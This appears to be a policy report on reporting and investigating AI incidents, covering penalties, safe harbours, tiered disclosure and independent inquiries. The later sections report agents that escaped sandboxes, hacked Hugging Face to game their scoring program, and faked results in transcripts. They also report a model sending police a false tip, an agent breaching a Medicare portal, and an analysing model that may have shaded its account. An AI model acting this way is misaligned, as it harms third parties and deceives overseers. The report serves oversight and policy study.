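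Secrecy is easier to justify for cyber incidents than for most product faults, because criminals can exploit an unrepaired weakness. A public account of an intrusion can also alert an attacker still inside a network that the company has noticed. Companies may also be more candid if they know that a report will stay confidential.

These reasons apply to only part of a record. Publishing the exact text of an attack, an unrepaired weakness or a victim's name can be dangerous, but publishing the type of incident, the month, the developer and the number of sessions usually isn't. A rule that exempts the whole report from disclosure, as New York's does, also withholds the harmless facts that researchers need.

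Tiered access gives different readers different parts of the record. EudraVigilance already works this way for medicines, with separate access rights for regulators, companies, academic researchers and the public. New York also has a simpler version for cyberattacks on local governments. Those reports are exempt from the public-records law, but the law published by the New York State Senate lets officials share them with municipalities, state agencies and federal law enforcement to counter threats. A system for AI incidents could combine the two:

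| Reader | What they would see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator and investigators | The whole record | At once |
| Other developers and security agencies | The method of attack and signs that reveal it, without the victim's name | Once the regulator has checked them, ideally within days |
| Approved researchers | Coded records with edited descriptions and session counts | Quarterly |
| Public | Developer, model version, type of incident, outcome and whether the developer has reduced the risk | Quarterly, with a delay for open cases |

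The model version is the most debatable item in the public tier. Customers need it to know whether they are affected, but if the model's weights are published, criminals can also use it to identify which copy to download. The regulator could then withhold the version while still naming the developer and warning known users directly.

Delays in publication also need a limit, because developers may never fully fix a weakness in an AI model. A fixed period, such as six months, would prevent permanent secrecy if the regulator had to justify each extension in writing.

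Tiered access has drawbacks. Each additional reader could leak records, and staff have to edit each record more than once. Researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement may find a serious problem and be unable to publish the evidence for it. The regulator also decides what everyone else sees, so it could hide its own failures to act. It should publish how many records it is withholding and why. Many doctors and engineers who worked on device safety didn't know that the FDA's hidden reports existed, so they had no reason to ask for them.

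## Penalties, legal protection and investigation after a report

A developer whose agent breaks into another company's network usually knows more about the intrusion than anyone else, but it also has the most to lose by reporting it. A report can lead to a fine, a lawsuit and lost customers, whereas a developer that keeps quiet may never be caught. Safety regulators have dealt with this problem by punishing failures to report and limiting the consequences of honest reports.

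### When concealment pays

Suppose an incident will cost a company an amount D if it becomes known. If the company hides the incident, there is a probability p that it comes out anyway, and the company then also pays a fine F for not reporting. Reporting costs D, and hiding costs p(D + F) on average. A company that cares only about money will therefore report if

F > D(1 − p)/p.

If exposure would cost a company $20 million and the chance of discovery is 25%, the fine for hiding an incident has to exceed $60 million to make reporting the better choice. If the chance of discovery is 80%, a fine of just over $5 million is enough. Companies also worry about their reputation and about employees who might talk, so the formula exaggerates the temptation to hide incidents. It still shows that a small fine achieves little when incidents are easy to hide.

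### Fines for late and misleading reports

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can fine companies for reporting a dangerous product late. The exercise company Peloton began receiving reports in December 2018 that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people and objects underneath it. By the time Peloton told the Commission, it knew of more than 150 incidents, including the death of a child. In January 2023 it agreed to pay about $19 million for reporting late and for distributing recalled treadmills. That was roughly 0.5% of its revenue in the previous financial year.

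A report filed on time can still mislead. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although its staff knew about it. The company later paid NHTSA $1.5 million, plus a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. Losing its Californian driverless permits three weeks after the crash hurt its business far more.

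An AI developer could mislead a regulator in the same way by reporting that an agent "accessed a server" without mentioning that it copied passwords. Staged reporting lets a company leave out facts it doesn't know yet, but not facts it has chosen to withhold. To determine why a fact was missing, a regulator needs a record of what the company's staff knew when they sent the report.

### Penalties in AI law

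| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general |

The state figures come from Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. New York originally set its penalties at $10 million and $30 million but cut them to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states' penalties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer in California therefore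 must report but doesn't face this penalty if it fails to.

For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine is $300 million, or 3% of revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.01%. Suppose exposure of an incident would cost the developer $20 million, whether it reports the incident or is found out. If the fine for not reporting is $1 million, reporting is cheaper only when the chance of discovery is above 95%. If the fine is $300 million, a chance of just over 6% is enough. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the deterrent is weaker in both cases.

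A daily penalty would put more pressure on a company that delays. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill by US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A 30-day delay could cost up to $7.5 million per violation. The bill would also create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce.

The EU can punish misleading answers as well as missing reports. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, a provider can be fined for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, or for refusing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. The AI Office has already sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. An omission like Cruise's in a reply to such a request could be punishable even if the original incident wasn't reportable.

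Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers took effect only in August 2026. An unclear reporting threshold also makes fines harder to impose. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report, and the Commission would struggle to prove negligence.

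Concealing an incident can be riskier for a developer if its employees might report it. California requires frontier developers to give a yearly notice of rights to the staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. CalMatters notes that employees' reports under the law's whistleblower protections are exempt from public-records requests. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter called for a dedicated EU channel for AI whistleblowers.

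### Reports that are not admissions of fault

A company may avoid reporting an injury because it fears that a victim's lawyer will treat the report as an admission of fault. Under the FDA's regulations, a report about a medical device is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the injury, and the manufacturer can deny that it did. Without such a rule, it would be hard to require companies to report injuries that they only suspect their products caused.

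Recital 10 of the Code of Practice, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, similarly records that signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". But the signatories are AI companies, so the owner of a hacked server has not signed the Code, and nothing in the recital prevents a court from considering the report.

Even if a report doesn't count as an admission of fault, plaintiffs can still use it to show what the developer knew and when. A stronger rule would bar the report as evidence. US law already does this for medical device reports by hospitals, which private parties can't use in civil lawsuits unless the hospital knew the information was false. Manufacturers' reports don't get the same protection.

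### Limited immunity for pilots

The Aviation Safety Reporting System goes further by protecting people from punishment. NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which can't take away a pilot's licence. NASA staff remove the names before sharing the reports.

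If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot meets these conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

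NASA's aviation reporting system has received more than two million reports. That doesn't prove that immunity made aviation safer, and pilots have other reasons to report, since unsafe airspace endangers them too. The system also protects individuals whose careers are at risk, whereas AI reporting laws mostly apply to companies. The FAA's policy for airlines is a closer match to those laws. An airline can usually avoid a fine if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the violation immediately and agrees to a lasting fix.

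### The White House's offer

The US government has recently moved from threatening legal liability towards leniency. In October 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A month later, the AI task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability. Its officials argued that existing standards for acting on cyber incidents may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing information.

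This account comes from an unnamed official who described a private meeting to Eastland. The offer, as reported, is much vaguer than the FAA's, and a company deciding whether to report an intrusion could hardly rely on it. It states no deadline for reporting and doesn't exclude deliberate or repeated violations. No agency has to follow a recommendation, and the offer concerns federal regulators, so a state attorney general or a victim could still sue.

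### Sharing information among competitors

Companies can also warn one another without involving a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats (such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model) and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients can use the information only for safety and security.

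Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties or lawsuits. The Forum therefore prefers voluntary channels for near misses and does not want participation to trigger a legal duty to report. It says the first year of its information-sharing agreement led to concrete security improvements at member companies, but gives no examples. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how companies use the agreement are unclear.

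This kind of sharing suits a jailbreak that works on several developers' models, because the recipients can test their own models the same day. It is less useful to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which isn't a member and would not have received a warning shared within the Forum in June that agents were escaping their sandbox. The Forum is exploring sharing with governments, but a company can still choose not to tell anyone about an incident that embarrasses it.

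### Investigators who cannot punish

In US aviation, enforcement and accident investigation belong to different agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration can fine an airline, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. The NTSB can compel witnesses and companies to provide evidence, but it can't fine anyone. Parties to a lawsuit for damages can't use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence, though they can use the underlying facts.

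The NTSB also investigates some road accidents. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB also blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and Uber's weak safety procedures. Prosecutors separately charged the driver but not the company.

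A purely criminal inquiry might have examined only the driver. The NTSB could also explain the software and the company's decisions, which other developers of self-driving cars needed to know about.

### What METR could and could not establish

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the Hugging Face breach, although no law required it to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms of their access. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth, and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

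About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. The unreleased research model accounted for around 95% of the attackers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers, as early accounts had claimed.

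The inquiry also found evidence of deception. Agents studied ways to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, all of them apparently small tests. This evidence is directly relevant to California's deception test, but it doesn't settle whether the deception increased catastrophic risk.

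OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and both sides agreed on seven questions. The inquiry therefore left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate.

The researchers also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It provided a much larger set after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. They estimate that they eventually had transcripts covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

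The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' behaviour too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. The outside researchers had not seen those findings beforehand and did not check them.

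The inquiry's most serious weakness was that it depended on an invitation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. They stand by their conclusions, and their openness makes the report more credible. But an investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't have had to weigh future invitations when writing the report.

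### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September 2026 from a research organisation, uses the breach to argue for broader reporting laws. California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. GovAI recommends that policymakers:

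1. require reports of near misses;
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

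Several of these proposals depend on one another. An investigator can do little if the developer has deleted its logs, and a victim can't ask the right company for logs until somebody has traced the agent. Better tracing would also make concealment riskier, because a company would know that its victim could identify it. The proposals for safe harbours and independent investigations are the most contentious, and the events of 2026 offer a way to test both.

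### Testing a safe harbour

The FAA's conditions for pilots can serve as a first draft of a safe harbour for AI developers, with "accident" replaced by "serious damage to a third party".

| Event in 2026 | Would the developer qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet in late May | Yes, if it had reported by early June | OpenAI's team noticed the access, and the attack on Hugging Face had not begun |
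| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | Probably | Anthropic told the police nine days after discovering it |
| OpenAI's agent breaches the Medicare portal | No | OpenAI waited about a month after discovery |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not | The damage was substantial, and staff had seen earlier warnings |

The safe harbour would have protected OpenAI most in May, when a report could have done the most good, and much less after the attack. The ten-day limit would also have given the company a reason not to wait a month in the Medicare case.

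One objection to a safe harbour is that it shields negligence. Reporting an incident shouldn't excuse a decision like the one OpenAI's on-call staff made in June to let the evaluation continue. The protection could be limited to what happened before the company recognised the danger. A company that reported an escape and then carried on without fixing the sandbox would be liable for the next escape. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* combines safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would also deny protection to a company that behaved like Cruise.

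A safe harbour that blocked lawsuits could also hurt victims. Hugging Face, for example, would have to pay for damage that another company's agents caused. A narrower rule could keep only the report out of court, as US law does for hospitals, and let victims use server logs and other evidence. The developer would still have to pay for the harm, but reporting wouldn't add to the case against it.

A safe harbour is also worth little where penalties are low. In California it would save a developer at most $1 million per violation, and many developers would worry far more about lawsuits and publicity. It would be a stronger incentive in the EU, where the possible fine is much larger. A state that wants to offer leniency may first need a penalty large enough that companies want to avoid it. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because nobody yet knows whether AI companies would respond to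 leniency.

### Testing compulsory investigations

Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety improvements. The Hugging Face inquiry shows what such an agency could add.

| | METR's voluntary inquiry | A compulsory inquiry on the NTSB's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | When the company agrees | When an incident meets a legal test |
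| Questions and dates | Set by OpenAI or agreed with it | Set by the investigator |
| Evidence | What OpenAI chose to provide | Whatever the investigator can legally demand |
| Main model | Not available | Available under secure conditions |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The investigator decides, within the law |

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR's own inquiry lacked this access, which is an important gap. Without it, an investigator can describe what the agents did but has difficulty showing why training made them do it, or whether a repair has worked.

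A compulsory inquiry could expose security details, because investigators might need the model's weights, its training methods and descriptions of weaknesses that OpenAI or Hugging Face had not yet fixed. They could reduce the risk of a leak by working on the developer's premises, as METR did, and by leaving the technical steps of an attack out of the public report. But the investigator should decide what is too dangerous to publish, because a company may call an embarrassing fact a security risk.

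The number of incidents is another difficulty. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. If each needed three people for six days and $400,000 of computing, the total would be 792 person-days and $17.6 million, excluding the time to write reports. Most cases would need much less, since the Hugging Face breach was unusually large. Even so, an agency should reserve full inquiries for incidents such as an agent taking control of an outsider's servers, and for near misses that reveal a new kind of failure.

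Legally requiring engineers to cooperate could also make them less candid. OpenAI's researchers helped METR willingly, whereas a witness under a legal demand may bring a lawyer and say as little as possible. The NTSB's rules partly address this problem by preventing its conclusions from being used against a company in a lawsuit for damages. An AI investigator would likewise need to be separate from the officials who impose fines. If the European Commission both investigated a breach and fined the developer, a careful lawyer would advise the developer's staff to treat every interview as evidence.

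In the United States, the investigator's independence from the government matters too. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the federal centre for AI standards, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, now report informally to a White House office. The White House has signed an accord with several of the companies that such a centre might have to investigate. An agency like the NTSB, with its own budget and fixed terms for its leaders, could more easily publish findings that embarrass a company or the government.
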